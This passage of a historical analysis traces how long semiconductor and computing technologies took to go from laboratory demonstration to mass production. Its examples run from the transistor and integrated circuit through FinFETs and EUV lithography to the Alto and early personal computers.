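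The effect of licensing is hard to separate from that of the junction transistor, a better transistor that had appeared in 1951 and would have attracted inventors in 1952 even without new licensing terms. Nagler and colleagues partly address this by comparing fields. They find an effect outside telecommunications but not within it, where Bell's dominance kept competitors out anyway. But a better transistor might also have attracted inventors mostly to markets that Bell did not control. The researchers also concede that they can't tell whether licensing led to more inventions or only to earlier ones. Earlier inventions alone could shorten the lag between demonstration and mass production, although a patented invention still has to be put into production.

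By 1959 newcomers (companies other than Western Electric and the old tube makers) had 63% of US semiconductor sales, according to Langlois and Steinmueller.

### The integrated circuit

By the late 1950s transistors were good enough for complex equipment, but someone had to wire thousands of them together, and every joint could fail. A British engineer had suggested in 1952 that a solid block might contain a whole circuit with no connecting wires. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments built a working example by hand in September 1958.

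Kilby's circuit showed that an integrated circuit could work, but it relied on tiny wires that someone had to attach. In 1959 Robert Noyce at Fairchild realized that metal strips could replace these wires on a wafer made with the planar process. The oxide on such a wafer is an insulator, so strips laid on top of it touch the silicon only through windows in the oxide. Manufacturers could therefore connect transistors with the same photographic methods they used to make them, which made it practical to produce integrated circuits in quantity.

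Putting several parts on one chip also made high yields essential. If each part works with probability p, and failures are independent, a circuit of n parts has

yield = pⁿ

If each part has a 90% chance of working, a circuit of 20 parts has a yield of only 12%. At 99%, the yield is 82%. These figures are invented, but they show why a manufacturer that could sell single transistors profitably might still struggle to make chips.

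Fairchild's engineers were finishing the industry's first family of chips in May 1961, according to the Computer History Museum, and equipment makers began designing them into aerospace computers that year. The chips were hard to sell elsewhere because they were slow, replaced only a handful of parts each, and cost many times as much as the transistors they replaced, as the museum's *1962* explains. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) gives a price of $32 for a chip in 1961, while Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) says many early ones cost more than $100.

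### Missiles, moon landings and hearing aids

The US government could justify such prices because weight and reliability mattered so much in a missile or spacecraft. The Air Force wanted its Minuteman missile to fly further without reducing its payload, and in 1962 it chose to make the electronics lighter rather than develop a new rocket motor. Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a report from the mid-1960s, records a successful flight test of the new guidance computer in 1964. NASA also chose chips in 1962 for the Apollo guidance computer, which used about 4,000 of them.

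History of Computer Communications gives the government's share of US chip shipments:

| Year | Total shipments ($ millions) | Government share |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% |

Electronics World put the military share in 1964 at only about 65%. NASA's purchases may explain part of the difference.

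Popular accounts often exaggerate Apollo's share of early chip purchases. NASA states that by 1963 work on the Apollo computer had used about 60% of the world's available chips, and FedTech repeats a claim that NASA was buying 60% of US production by the mid-1960s. The mid-1960s figure is hard to believe. According to the Computer History Museum, the Apollo computers used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in total. Total chip shipments from 1962 to 1965 were worth $140 million. Fairchild, a major supplier, shipped about 100,000 chips for Apollo in 1964, when the industry sold about 2 million. A 60% share is plausible only for a brief period at the start, when hardly anyone else was buying. By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single customer.

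Government orders probably did shorten the wait for cheap chips, because they gave manufacturers years of paid practice at making them. The average chip cost roughly $20 in 1964. By November 1965 an industrial customer could buy a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, for a dollar. Government research money seems to have been less effective. Langlois and Steinmueller point out that Fairchild developed the planar process with private money, though with military customers in mind, and made obsolete most of the production lines the military had helped to fund.

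Private customers were slow to adopt chips. Zenith put one in a hearing aid in 1964, but consumer products made up less than 2% of chip sales that year. Scientific Data Systems, a new company, also shipped the first commercial computer with integrated circuits in 1964. IBM did not follow until 1969, according to History of Computer Communications.

### The metal-oxide transistor

Shockley had tried in 1945 to make a simpler device, in which a voltage on a metal plate would control the current at the surface of a semiconductor. It failed, and Bardeen suspected that electrons trapped at the surface were the cause. The Computer History Museum's *1947* describes how work on this failure led to the point-contact transistor. In 1959 two other Bell researchers, Mohamed Atalla and Dawon Kahng, made the original idea work by putting a layer of silicon dioxide between the metal and the silicon, which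 reduced the trapping of electrons at the surface. The metal-oxide transistor took fewer steps to make than a junction transistor and less room on a chip, but manufacturers did not use it in large volumes until about 1970.

The main cause was sodium, which is in table salt, sweat and many factory chemicals. A junction transistor controls current inside the crystal, but a metal-oxide transistor does so right under the oxide, where any stray electric charge has the same effect as a voltage on the metal. Sodium ions are charged and can drift through the oxide, especially when it is warm. A transistor could pass every test at the factory and then gradually begin switching at the wrong voltage. The largest possible change is

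change in switching voltage = charge per unit area ÷ capacitance per unit area

An oxide layer a tenth of a micrometer thick has a capacitance of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ farads per square centimeter. A trillion sodium ions on each square centimeter carry 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ coulombs, enough to shift the switching voltage by more than 4 volts. That is only one ion for about every 700 silicon atoms at the surface. Many circuits of the time could not tolerate a shift of even one volt.

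In the mid-1960s engineers at Fairchild and elsewhere traced the drift to sodium. They cleaned up their furnaces, chemicals and metal, and some added a layer of glass containing phosphorus, which traps the sodium. The first metal-oxide chips had gone on sale in 1964, but an early attempt to build a calculator around them ran into production problems. Sharp had more success in 1969 with a desktop calculator that used chips from Autonetics, which had designed Minuteman's guidance computer. In 1970 Intel introduced a memory chip that stored 1,024 bits, and computer makers soon bought it in large numbers. The microprocessor followed a year later.

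### The three lags

The choice of start event matters most for the original transistor. The lag is 6 years counting from the point-contact device, but only 2 counting from the junction transistor, the design Raytheon mass-produced. The end date is least certain for the integrated circuit. 1966 is a reasonable choice because by then simple chips were cheap and private customers were buying almost half of all shipments, but 1965 or 1967 would also be defensible.

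| Technology | Laboratory demonstration | Mass production | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | Bardeen and Brattain's point-contact device amplifies a signal, 1947 | Raytheon makes junction transistors for hearing aids, 1953 | 6 years |
| Integrated circuit | Kilby builds a circuit in one piece of semiconductor, 1958 | Manufacturers sell cheap chips in quantity to private customers, about 1966 | About 8 years |
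| Metal-oxide transistor | Atalla and Kahng make a working device, 1959 | Manufacturers supply calculator and memory chips in volume, about 1970 | About 11 years |

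## New transistor designs and production methods since the 1990s

Since the 1990s chipmakers have changed the wiring on their chips, the insulation and shape of the transistor, and the light that prints the patterns. Some of these changes took decades to reach the market, even though chipmakers already had factories, customers and a shared plan for what to change next. The newest transistor design and the newest printing method each took 34 years from laboratory demonstration to first sale, whereas copper wiring went from working test chips to a product in about 5 years. Chipmakers did without the new transistor design for decades because older designs still worked, but they wanted the new printing method long before anyone could make it productive enough.

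### Four changes to the chip

A wire's electrical resistance is

resistance = resistivity × length ÷ cross-sectional area

so thinner wires carry signals less well, while smaller transistors switch faster. By the 1990s the aluminum wires on the fastest chips were becoming a bottleneck. Copper has about 37% less resistivity, but its atoms drift into silicon and ruin transistors, and manufacturers had no practical way to etch it into wires as they did with aluminum. IBM's engineers instead cut trenches in the insulator, lined them with a barrier metal, filled them with copper by electroplating and polished off the excess. The company had copper-wired test chips by about 1993, announced the process in 1997 and was selling processors made with it in 1998. Intel followed in 2001.

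The next problem was the silicon dioxide under the gate, the electrode that switches a transistor on and off. Manufacturers had thinned this layer with each process generation to strengthen the gate's control. At a 2001 symposium, recorded in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), Robert Doering of Texas Instruments described an experimental Intel transistor whose oxide was 0.8 nanometers thick, less than three layers of atoms. Electrons leak straight through so thin a layer by quantum tunneling. The gate's control depends on

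capacitance per unit area = constant × k ÷ thickness

where k is a property of the insulator, about 4 for silicon dioxide and about 20 for hafnium oxide. A "high-k" layer of hafnium oxide can therefore be 4 nanometers thick and work as well as 0.8 nanometers of silicon dioxide, with far less leakage. University laboratories had made such transistors by about 2000, but Doering pointed out that nobody yet knew whether any high-k material would be reliable enough. Intel sold the first processors with high-k insulation and metal gates in 2007, and its main rivals caught up around 2011.

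Transistors also leak when the channel, the strip of silicon that the current crosses, is very short. A gate on top controls the silicon just beneath it, but current can leak through the silicon deeper down. In 1989 researchers at Hitachi demonstrated a transistor with its channel in an upright fin of silicon, so the gate could wrap around its sides. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the idea in the late 1990s and named it the FinFET. Intel announced its production version in 2011 and began selling processors that used it in 2012.

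Other manufacturers took longer to mass-produce FinFETs. Samsung and TSMC were both mass-producing FinFET phone chips by 2015, slightly earlier than expected by the consultant Handel Jones. In March 2012, in *Feature dimension reduction slowdown* (2012), he forecast that none of them would make FinFETs in high volume until 2016 or 2017. Phone chips combine transistors with several different switching voltages, which was hard to arrange with fins, and designers would need new libraries of standard circuits. Jones estimated the cost of designing one complex chip at $200 million to $500 million.

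A gate-all-around transistor extends the same idea by enclosing the channel with the gate on every side. Toshiba's researchers demonstrated one in 1988, a year before Hitachi's fin, using an upright silicon pillar. Today's version uses a stack of thin horizontal sheets. The manufacturer grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches away the silicon-germanium and fills the gaps with gate material. IBM and its partners demonstrated such a device in 2017. Samsung began production in 2022, 5 years later and 34 years after Toshiba's pillar, and TSMC followed in 2025. For most of those 34 years, manufacturers could still shrink flat transistors and then FinFETs, so they had no good reason to pay for a design that was harder to make.

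### From research device to fab

In *SEMATECH における研究とイノベーション戦略*, a talk about the chip industry's research consortium SEMATECH, Jammy (2013) estimated that a new concept takes ten years or more to become manufacturable. The industry's plan, *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2011), has a similar timetable, in which the first conference papers on a new device appear up to about 12 years before the product, and the first papers on circuits made from it up to about 5 years before.

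Much of the work between laboratory demonstration and mass production is integration, which means fitting the new device into a complete manufacturing process. A transistor that works on its own may not survive the hundreds of other steps in that process. The metal gates that Intel introduced in 2007, for instance, could not withstand the heat of another step, so Intel's engineers formed each transistor around a temporary silicon gate, did the heating, then dissolved the temporary gate and put metal in its place.

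Reliability testing comes next, and engineers can't wait ten years to see whether a chip lasts ten years. They run it hot, and often at a higher voltage, to make it age faster. For many kinds of failure the speed-up from heat is roughly

speed-up = e^[(E ÷ k_B) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

where the temperatures are in kelvins, E is the energy barrier that the damaging process has to overcome and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. With a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125 °C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55 °C, so a test of six weeks can represent nearly nine years of use. This only works if the engineers know E. A new material may fail in a new way, and they then have to run tests at several temperatures to work out what they are dealing with.

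Meanwhile, a pilot line, a small version of the production line, makes whole wafers of test chips. These chips often contain large blocks of memory, because engineers can use the address of a failed memory cell to find the defect on the chip. Yield rises as they identify and fix the most common cause of failure, then move on to the next.

A chip manufacturer has to order machines well before the yield is good. According to the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, toolmakers must deliver early versions two to three years before first production, and they develop the production version one to two years before it. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, Intel says that the newest lithography machine, priced at about $380 million, takes 250 engineers six months to assemble on site. Customers then test sample chips for one month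 to a year before approving shipments.

After all this, the expansion to mass production is surprisingly quick. A large fab takes 9 to 12 months to go from 20 wafers a month to 20,000. In ITRS's example each wafer holds 430 chips and 70% of them work:

430 × 20,000 × 70% = about 6 million chips a month

The fab's output grows a thousandfold in less than a year, from about 6,000 a month. A manufacturer can do this because it already has the building, most of the machines and the customers.

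### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Lithography machines project the pattern on a mask onto a wafer. The smallest feature they can print is

feature size = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ depends on the process and can't go below 0.25. The best machines of the 2000s used light of 193 nanometers with an aperture of 1.35. If k₁ is 0.32, they print features of 46 nanometers. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and even with an aperture of only 0.33 it gives 13 nanometers.

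Hiroo Kinoshita's group at the Japanese telephone company NTT printed the first patterns using extreme ultraviolet light in 1985. Kinoshita (2005) recalls in *History of extreme ultraviolet lithography* that the mirrors were so badly aligned that most of the early patterns were severely distorted, and that the audience did not believe the group when it reported a clear set of lines in 1986. American researchers also met a hostile reception in the late 1980s, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by the Dutch toolmaker ASML. ASML started its own program in 1997 and shipped prototypes to research centers in Belgium and New York State in 2006. One of them produced the first full-size test chips in 2008.

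Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass. The machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses, and even a good EUV mirror, made of dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, reflects only about 70% of the light. After n mirrors the remaining share is

0.7ⁿ

which is 12% after six reflections and under 3% after ten. Designers therefore had to use as few mirrors as possible, and each one had to be almost perfectly shaped.

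Around 1990 the best mirrors of the required curved shape were accurate to about 8 nanometers, but a practical machine needed 0.5 nanometers or better. The pair that Kinoshita received in 1993 had errors of 1.5 and 1.8 nanometers. The mirror makers believed that they could polish no more accurately than they could measure, so researchers developed better ways of measuring the surface with interference patterns. By 2000 the mirrors were accurate to 0.3 nanometers. Hofman reports that everyone had expected the optics to be the hardest part.

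The light source turned out to be worse. According to Kinoshita, sources gave about 10 watts in 2005, and a machine would need 115 watts to process 100 wafers an hour. In 2012, the sources in ASML's first pre-production machines still delivered no more than 11 watts while exposing wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a source runs under easier conditions in a laboratory than in a working machine, but the industry was still far short of its target.

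The power target for the light source also changed, because the amount of light a machine needs depends on the resist, the light-sensitive film on the wafer. Kinoshita hoped for a resist that would need only 1 millijoule per square centimeter, which would have cut the required power to about 30 watts. The resists listed in *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, an ASML presentation (Fomenkov, 2019), needed between 21 and 58 millijoules.

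ASML's source fires a laser at 50,000 tiny droplets of molten tin a second. A first pulse spreads each droplet out, and a second turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. According to Fomenkov's figures, the main pulses deliver 21,500 watts to the tin, which converts 6% of that, about 1,290 watts, into useful light. After losses at the mirror that collects the light and elsewhere, 250 watts enter the rest of the machine. Tin also dirties the collecting mirror, which technicians then have to replace.

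| ASML machine | Source power (watts) | Loss of mirror reflectivity per billion pulses | Hours to replace the mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3300B | 80 | 0.6% | 120 |
| NXE:3350B | 125 | 0.4% | 50 |
| NXE:3400B | 250 | 0.15% | 28 |

The first of these models shipped in 2013. Sources of 250 watts, enough to process about 125 wafers an hour, began shipping at the end of 2017, and chipmakers started to invest heavily in 2018. According to Bits&Chips' *ASML's road to 1000 watt EUV source power*, the weak source was by far the main reason EUV wasn't introduced around 2010 as planned.

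EUV masks were the other serious problem. Since light can't pass through the mask, it has to be a mirror as well, and a speck buried under its reflective layers can print on every chip. Mask makers start from a blank, a coated plate with no pattern yet. Semiconductor Digest's *SEMATECH reports EUV lithography mask defect and cleaning breakthroughs* gives the requirement as fewer than 0.003 defects per square centimeter, counting anything down to 25 nanometers. On a usable area of 13.2 by 13.2 centimeters, this comes to

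13.2 × 13.2 × 0.003 = 0.52

or about one defect for every two blanks. The best blanks reported by SEMATECH's researchers were well short of it:

| Year | Defects on the best blanks | Smallest defects counted (nanometers) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18 | 73 |
| 2008 | 8 | 53 |
| 2012 | 8 | 50 |
| 2014 | 0 | 100 |

The figures for 2005 and 2008 come from SPIE's *Overcoming mask blank defects in EUV lithography*, and the later ones from *SEMATECH achieves world-class defect reductions in EUV* (2012) and Mcgill's *Researchers achieve breakthrough defect reductions in EUV mask blanks* (2014). The zero for 2014 refers only to large defects. The best blank of 2012 was barely better than that of 2008, but by then SEMATECH also had a process that could produce blanks with fewer than 20 defects, which matters more to a factory than a single good blank. Mask makers could tolerate some defects by positioning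 the pattern so that dark areas covered them.

New particles can also land on a mask while it is in use. Fomenkov gives a target of less than one per 10,000 wafers, and ASML's machines had reached about one per 10,000 by 2019. A thin protective film keeps particles off the mask, but in 2018 it let through only 83% of the light on each pass. The light has to cross the film twice, so the film reduced the usable power from the light source by about 31%.

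Samsung sold the first phones containing chips made with EUV in 2019, 34 years after the first EUV pattern and nine years after ASML delivered a pre-production machine to Samsung. During those nine years, chipmakers waited for a stronger light source and adapted their masks, resists and design software. Hofman quotes ASML's Jos Benschop as saying that chipmakers needed one or two process generations to learn to use the machines. By 2019 ASML had spent more than 6 billion euros on the research over 17 years, according to its *EUV lithography systems*.

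Improvements to a finished machine also take time to reach production. Fomenkov said an EUV light source usually takes about two years to go from research to product. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the strongest industrial source produced 600 watts and ASML had demonstrated 1,000. According to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, ASML expects the 1,000-watt source to be ready for mass production by 2030, about four years after the demonstration.

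### The industry roadmap

A chipmaker can't use a new lithography machine without suitable masks and resists, and their suppliers would lose money if they were ready years before the machine. From 1992 the American industry dealt with this by publishing a roadmap, a set of tables listing the features chips would need in each future year. Doering called the first edition a rushed job, partly a response to a government request for research priorities. Foreign companies joined fully in 1999. By 2001 the roadmap had about 200 American participants, almost half from chipmakers and about 30% from suppliers.

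IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), the successor to this plan, claims that the earlier plan was a considerable success. In 1998 the earlier plan set out three changes to the transistor: stretching the silicon to speed up the current, high-k insulation with metal gates, and the FinFET. Manufacturers introduced them in 2003, 2007 and 2011. This is decent evidence that the plan guided suppliers and researchers towards the right technologies, though leakage would have forced chipmakers to look for new insulators anyway.

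The roadmap's dates were less accurate. The ITRS acknowledges that it had scheduled the FinFET for 2015, so Intel was four years ahead of that schedule. The roadmap did not require companies to wait for one another, and a lead of several years over rivals is worth a lot of money. The same edition scheduled transistors with channels made of new high-mobility materials for 2019 and considered moving the date up to 2015, but compounds such as indium gallium arsenide still have not replaced silicon in mass-produced processors.

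Forecasts for EUV lithography were all too early. Benschop once predicted volume production in 2006. In 2001 Doering thought a commercial system might exist by 2008 or earlier, and by 2005 the ITRS roadmap date was 2009. Roadmap dates showed when chipmakers would need smaller features, not when the tin plasma light source would be bright enough to print them. The ITRS itself considered its targets a reasonable guide to forecasting only when a manufacturing solution or an acceptable workaround was already known. EUV had no manufacturing solution yet, but chipmakers worked around the missing machines by printing one layer in several exposures with the old 193-nanometer light, which kept chips improving in the meantime.

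Companies may also decline to pay for a change even when the industry has set a shared date for it. Allan (2010) presented the roadmap's plan for wafers 45 centimeters across, with pilot lines in 2012 and production between 2014 and 2016. The industry dropped the idea, and the standard wafer is still 30 centimeters across.

### China's attempt to catch up

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and export controls have kept it from selling any to China. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a government project in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025 after a six-year effort. The team included former ASML engineers and used parts salvaged from older ASML machines. The prototype generates EUV light but had produced no working chips by December 2025. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close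 to the project consider 2030 more realistic. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported that it had still produced none by August 2026. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, publicly confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV lithography.

The Chinese team has clearly skipped a good deal. Western and Japanese researchers needed about 20 years to get from Kinoshita's first lines to ASML's prototypes of 2006, and much of that time went on finding out which wavelength, mirrors and source would work. A follower can begin with the answers. (ASML told Reuters that its first working prototype dates from 2001, which makes the early phase about 16 years. Hofman's history says only that ASML assigned a team to build one that year.)

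The later stages show much less sign of a shortcut. ASML's prototypes produced full-size test chips two years after delivery, and the Chinese project is allowing three to five years for a similar step, though with a cruder machine. The first products came 11 years after ASML's test chips. If China gets working chips in 2030 and needs only half that time afterward, it will reach mass production around 2035 or 2036.

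Two Chinese start-ups are developing EUV light sources that are still far from ready for commercial chip production. Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt source in October 2026 and says it needs three to five more years to commercialize the technology. A commercial machine needs roughly 500 watts, according to the Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Langdao Silex's source is similar to Western sources of 2007 to 2012, or somewhat worse if, as Tom's Hardware suspects, the company measured the power at the plasma, before the losses at the collecting mirror. In November a second company, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million to develop its own prototype source, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). Its chief executive says chipmakers could already use the prototype to inspect chips and develop resists, which are both easier than printing.

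Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, doubts that China will have an EUV machine for high-volume manufacturing within a decade. In The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, he notes that Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never produced one. China's record with older machines supports his caution. The Shanghai company SMEE, founded in 2002, now mass-produces machines that use light of 365 and 248 nanometers, according to Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, but these wavelengths predate the 193-nanometer generation. For most of that time, however, Chinese fabs could buy better machines from ASML, so SMEE had few eager customers. A Chinese EUV machine that worked even moderately well would have eager customers immediately, and a government willing to cover the losses.

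### The lags compared

In the table, "first sale" means the first sale of a product containing a chip made with the new technology. The later demonstration is the one closest to what manufacturers eventually used. The last column gives the year by which at least two rival companies were mass-producing chips with the technology.

| Change | First laboratory demonstration | Later demonstration | First sale | Lag from first demonstration to first sale | Lag from later demonstration to first sale | Two rivals in mass production |
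|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper wiring | IBM, about 1993 | None | IBM, 1998 | About 5 years | – | About 2000 |
| High-k insulation and metal gate | University laboratories, about 2000 | Intel, 2003 | Intel, 2007 | About 7 years | 4 years | About 2011 |
| FinFET | Hitachi, 1989 | Berkeley, 1998 | Intel, 2012 | 23 years | 14 years | 2015 |
| Gate-all-around transistor | Toshiba, 1988 | IBM and partners, 2017 | Samsung, 2022 | 34 years | 5 years | 2025 |
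| EUV lithography | NTT, 1985 | ASML, 2006 | Samsung, 2019 | 34 years | 13 years | 2019 |

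## Personal computers

Ready-made personal computers reached mass production about 6 years after Intel made the first microprocessor, the part that made them cheap. Computers with a mouse and a graphical screen, the kind people use today, reached it about 16 years after their first public demonstration. The early machines needed only one new component, the microprocessor, because keyboards, televisions and cassette recorders were already on sale. Graphical computers needed so much memory and other hardware that few people could afford one until nearly all the parts were cheap.

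### A computer built around one cheap part

A microprocessor is a computer's central processor on a single chip. Before it existed, engineers built processors from dozens or hundreds of simpler chips. In 1969 the Japanese calculator company Busicom asked Intel for a set of chips for a new calculator. Intel engineer Ted Hoff proposed a general-purpose chip that a program could make work as a calculator. Intel delivered the chip in early 1971 and offered it to other customers that November for about $1,000 (Campbell-Kelly, Aspray and colleagues, *The Shaping of the Personal Computer*, 2013).

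The microprocessor went from working chip to open sale in less than a year, but no computer built around one sold well until 1975. The first microprocessor was expensive and handled only four bits at a time. The Intel 8080, released in April 1974, handled eight, and competition soon brought the price of such chips down to around $100. In January 1975, nine months after the 8080 came out, a tiny New Mexico firm called MITS announced the Altair 8800.

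The Altair was a $397 kit with 256 bytes of memory and no keyboard or screen. Its owner entered a program by flipping switches and read the result from a pattern of lights, and the assembled computer did not always work. Its maker, MITS, still took more than $1 million in orders in the first three months, enough for about 2,500 kits if customers bought nothing else. The buyers were hobbyists who wanted a computer at home, and the alternative was a minicomputer at about $20,000.

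Small firms could enter this market because Intel and its rivals had already done the hardest part of the design. They sold the same general-purpose chip to makers of many products, so no single customer had to pay for its development. Steve Wozniak, who worked on calculators at Hewlett-Packard, built the first Apple computer within a few weeks of discovering the Altair at a hobbyists' club. He and Steve Jobs assembled about 200 by hand. Other people sold products that made up for the Altair's shortcomings. Companies of two or three people made extra memory boards, and Bill Gates and Paul Allen wrote a version of the programming language BASIC in six weeks.

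Three companies brought out ready-made computers for ordinary consumers in 1977, and these were the first to sell in large numbers. Creative Computing (1984) describes an earlier ready-made computer, the Sphere from 1975, which had its processor, keyboard and display in one case.

| Computer | First sale | Price | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altair 8800 | 1975 | $397 as a kit | Over $1 million in orders in three months |
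| Apple II | 1977 | $1,298 without a screen | Most of the 130,000 computers Apple sold before September 1980 |
| Commodore PET | 1977 | Less than an Apple II | Several hundred thousand in all |
| Tandy TRS-80 | 1977 | $399, using the buyer's television | More than the Apple II until 1982 or 1983 |
| IBM PC | 1981 | $2,880 fully equipped | By one estimate, 45,000 a month in late 1983 |

The comparison between Tandy and Apple comes from *Was the TRS-80 once the top-selling computer?*, which warns that firm sales figures for the period are hard to find.

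IBM normally took three years to bring out a product, partly because it made almost every component itself. For the PC it bought microprocessors from Intel, disk drives from Tandon, power supplies from Zenith and an operating system from Microsoft. A manager proposed the project in July 1980 and IBM launched the computer on 12 August 1981, then decided within days to quadruple production. Other companies could buy the same parts, so they could copy the PC almost as quickly. Compaq built its first compatible machine in 1982 and sold $110 million worth in its first full year. Thirteen months is a good estimate of how long a large company needs to assemble a product from parts that are already on sale, but it is of little use for predicting how long a product will take if it still depends on a laboratory invention.

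### From the mouse to Windows 95

Douglas Engelbart, a researcher at SRI in California, and another engineer built the first mouse around 1965. At a San Francisco conference in 1968, Engelbart demonstrated a system that kept all of a group's written work in a computer and displayed it instantly on a screen. The system was too expensive to be practical, according to Lampson (1988). After the demonstration, Lampson helped design the computer that brought these ideas closer to a product.

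That computer was the Alto, built at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which the copier company Xerox had founded in 1970. PARC hired some of Engelbart's colleagues, as IEEE Spectrum's *50 Years Later, We’re Still Living in the Xerox Alto’s World* recounts. The Alto was running by April 1973. It had a mouse, a connection to other Altos, and a page-shaped screen that could show any typeface or drawing.

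The screen was the expensive part, because of the memory behind it. An Apple II stored one byte for each character, and a screen with 24 lines of 40 characters took 960 bytes. The Alto stored one bit for every dot, whether black or white. The hardware's chief designer, Thacker, in *Personal Distributed Computing*, gives the screen as 606 dots by 808:

606 × 808 ÷ 8 = about 61,000 bytes

This was nearly half of the Alto's 128 kilobytes, and 64 times what the Apple II's text needed.

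Xerox built about 1,500 Altos, mostly for its own staff, and announced a commercial successor, the Star, in 1981. Each Star workstation cost about $16,600. Apple's Macintosh followed in January 1984 at $2,495. It had 128 kilobytes of memory, the same as the original Alto, but Apple saved money with a much smaller screen (512 dots by 342) and a floppy disk drive in place of the Alto's 2.5-megabyte hard disk.

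Most computer users didn't get a mouse until Windows 95 came out, about 30 years after the first mouse. Buxton considers 20 years typical for computing technologies. The success of the IBM PC probably slowed adoption, because by 1984 businesses owned thousands of programs written for its text screen and had little reason to replace them. Windows 95 also needed at least 4 megabytes of memory, 32 times as much as the first Alto or Macintosh had, because software makers had found new uses for memory as it became cheaper.

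| Laboratory demonstration | First sale of a computer based on it | Lag to first sale | Mass production | Lag to mass production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor, 1971 | Altair, 1975 | 4 years | Apple II, PET and TRS-80, 1977 | 6 years |
| Engelbart's system, 1968 | PERQ workstation, 1980 | 12 years | Macintosh, 1984 | 16 years |
| Alto, 1973 | PERQ workstation, 1980 | 7 years | Macintosh, 1984 | 11 years |

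The PERQ came from a small Pittsburgh company. Buxton believes it was the first computer on the market with a mouse.

### When an Alto became affordable

In Lampson (1972), in *Why Alto*, a memo that asked for 10 to 30 of the machines, the expected cost is $10,500 each, split about equally between the disk, the memory and everything else. This would put the memory at $3,500. *A discussion of the origins of PARC's Alto system*, an extract from the book *Fumbling the Future*, agrees on the total for parts but puts the memory at $7,000. Assembly and other costs brought the first Altos to about $18,000, according to Thacker, and a redesign in 1975 cut this to about $12,000. (Computer History Museum's *Alto I CPU with monitor, mouse, keyboard and 5-key chording keyset* gives $12,000 for the very first one, but Thacker's own paper is more detailed.)

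The Alto's 128 kilobytes come to 1,048,576 bits, so it is easy to work out what the same memory would have cost later:

| Date | Price of one unit | Units needed | Cost of 128 kilobytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1973 | 1-kilobit chip, $4 | 1,024 | $4,096 |
| January 1977 | 16-kilobyte card, $529 | 8 | $4,232 |
| Early 1981 | 64-kilobit chip, about $25 | 16 | $400 |
| Late 1981 | 64-kilobit chip, about $5 | 16 | $80 |
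| January 1985 | 256-kilobit chip, $8.95 | 4 | $36 |
| September 1985 | 256-kilobit chip, $2.95 | 4 | $12 |

The 1973 price, from Electronics (1973), is the average that Intel's sales manager expected for six million chips. The 1985 prices, from Tedium (2016), are what readers of a computer magazine paid. The 1977 figure, from *Processor Technology Advert*, looks out of place because it is the retail price of a finished card rather than of bare chips. At that price, an Alto's worth of memory would have cost a hobbyist more than three times the price of an Apple II, which came out that year.

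From 1973 to January 1985, the cost of the memory fell by about a third every year. Much of the fall came from denser chips, since manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of a chip about every three years, according to the Computer History Museum's *MOS DRAMs Replace Magnetic Core Arrays*. This period was not unusual. *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, by AI Impacts, a group that collects data for forecasting AI, finds that the price of memory fell about tenfold every five years between 1957 and 2020, after adjusting for inflation.

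By 1981, then, memory was no longer a serious obstacle. The complete computer took longer, because the disk, the screen and the processor did not get cheaper as fast as memory did. Lampson estimates that an Alto on sale in 1974 would have cost $40,000, and that by 1984 about $3,500 bought a computer with four times the memory and disk storage, though only half the display. If the price fell at a steady rate between those two dates, it dropped by 21.6% a year:

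price after t years = $40,000 × 0.784ᵗ

| Year | Estimated price of an Alto or its equivalent |
|---|---|
| 1974 | $40,000 |
| 1977 | $19,300 |
| 1980 | $9,300 |
| 1981 | $7,300 |
| 1982 | $5,700 |
| 1984 | $3,500 |

An Apple II with the VisiCalc spreadsheet program cost about $3,000, which Campbell-Kelly and colleagues note a manager could pay from a departmental budget. By the formula above, an Alto would have reached that price in the second half of 1984. This estimate is rough because it relies on two prices recalled from memory, for different machines, but it is close to the launch date of the Macintosh.

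Lampson writes that PARC's researchers deliberately worked on systems 5 to 10 years before these could become commercial products. They were better at forecasting components than systems. In 1972 Thacker predicted that the Alto's memory would cost $35 in the early 1980s, which was right to within a few years. In the same year Lampson predicted that by about 1977 a computer as powerful as a large IBM mainframe would cost perhaps $500 to make. Around 1977, Xerox was still spending about $12,000 on each Alto.

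### Why Xerox did not profit more

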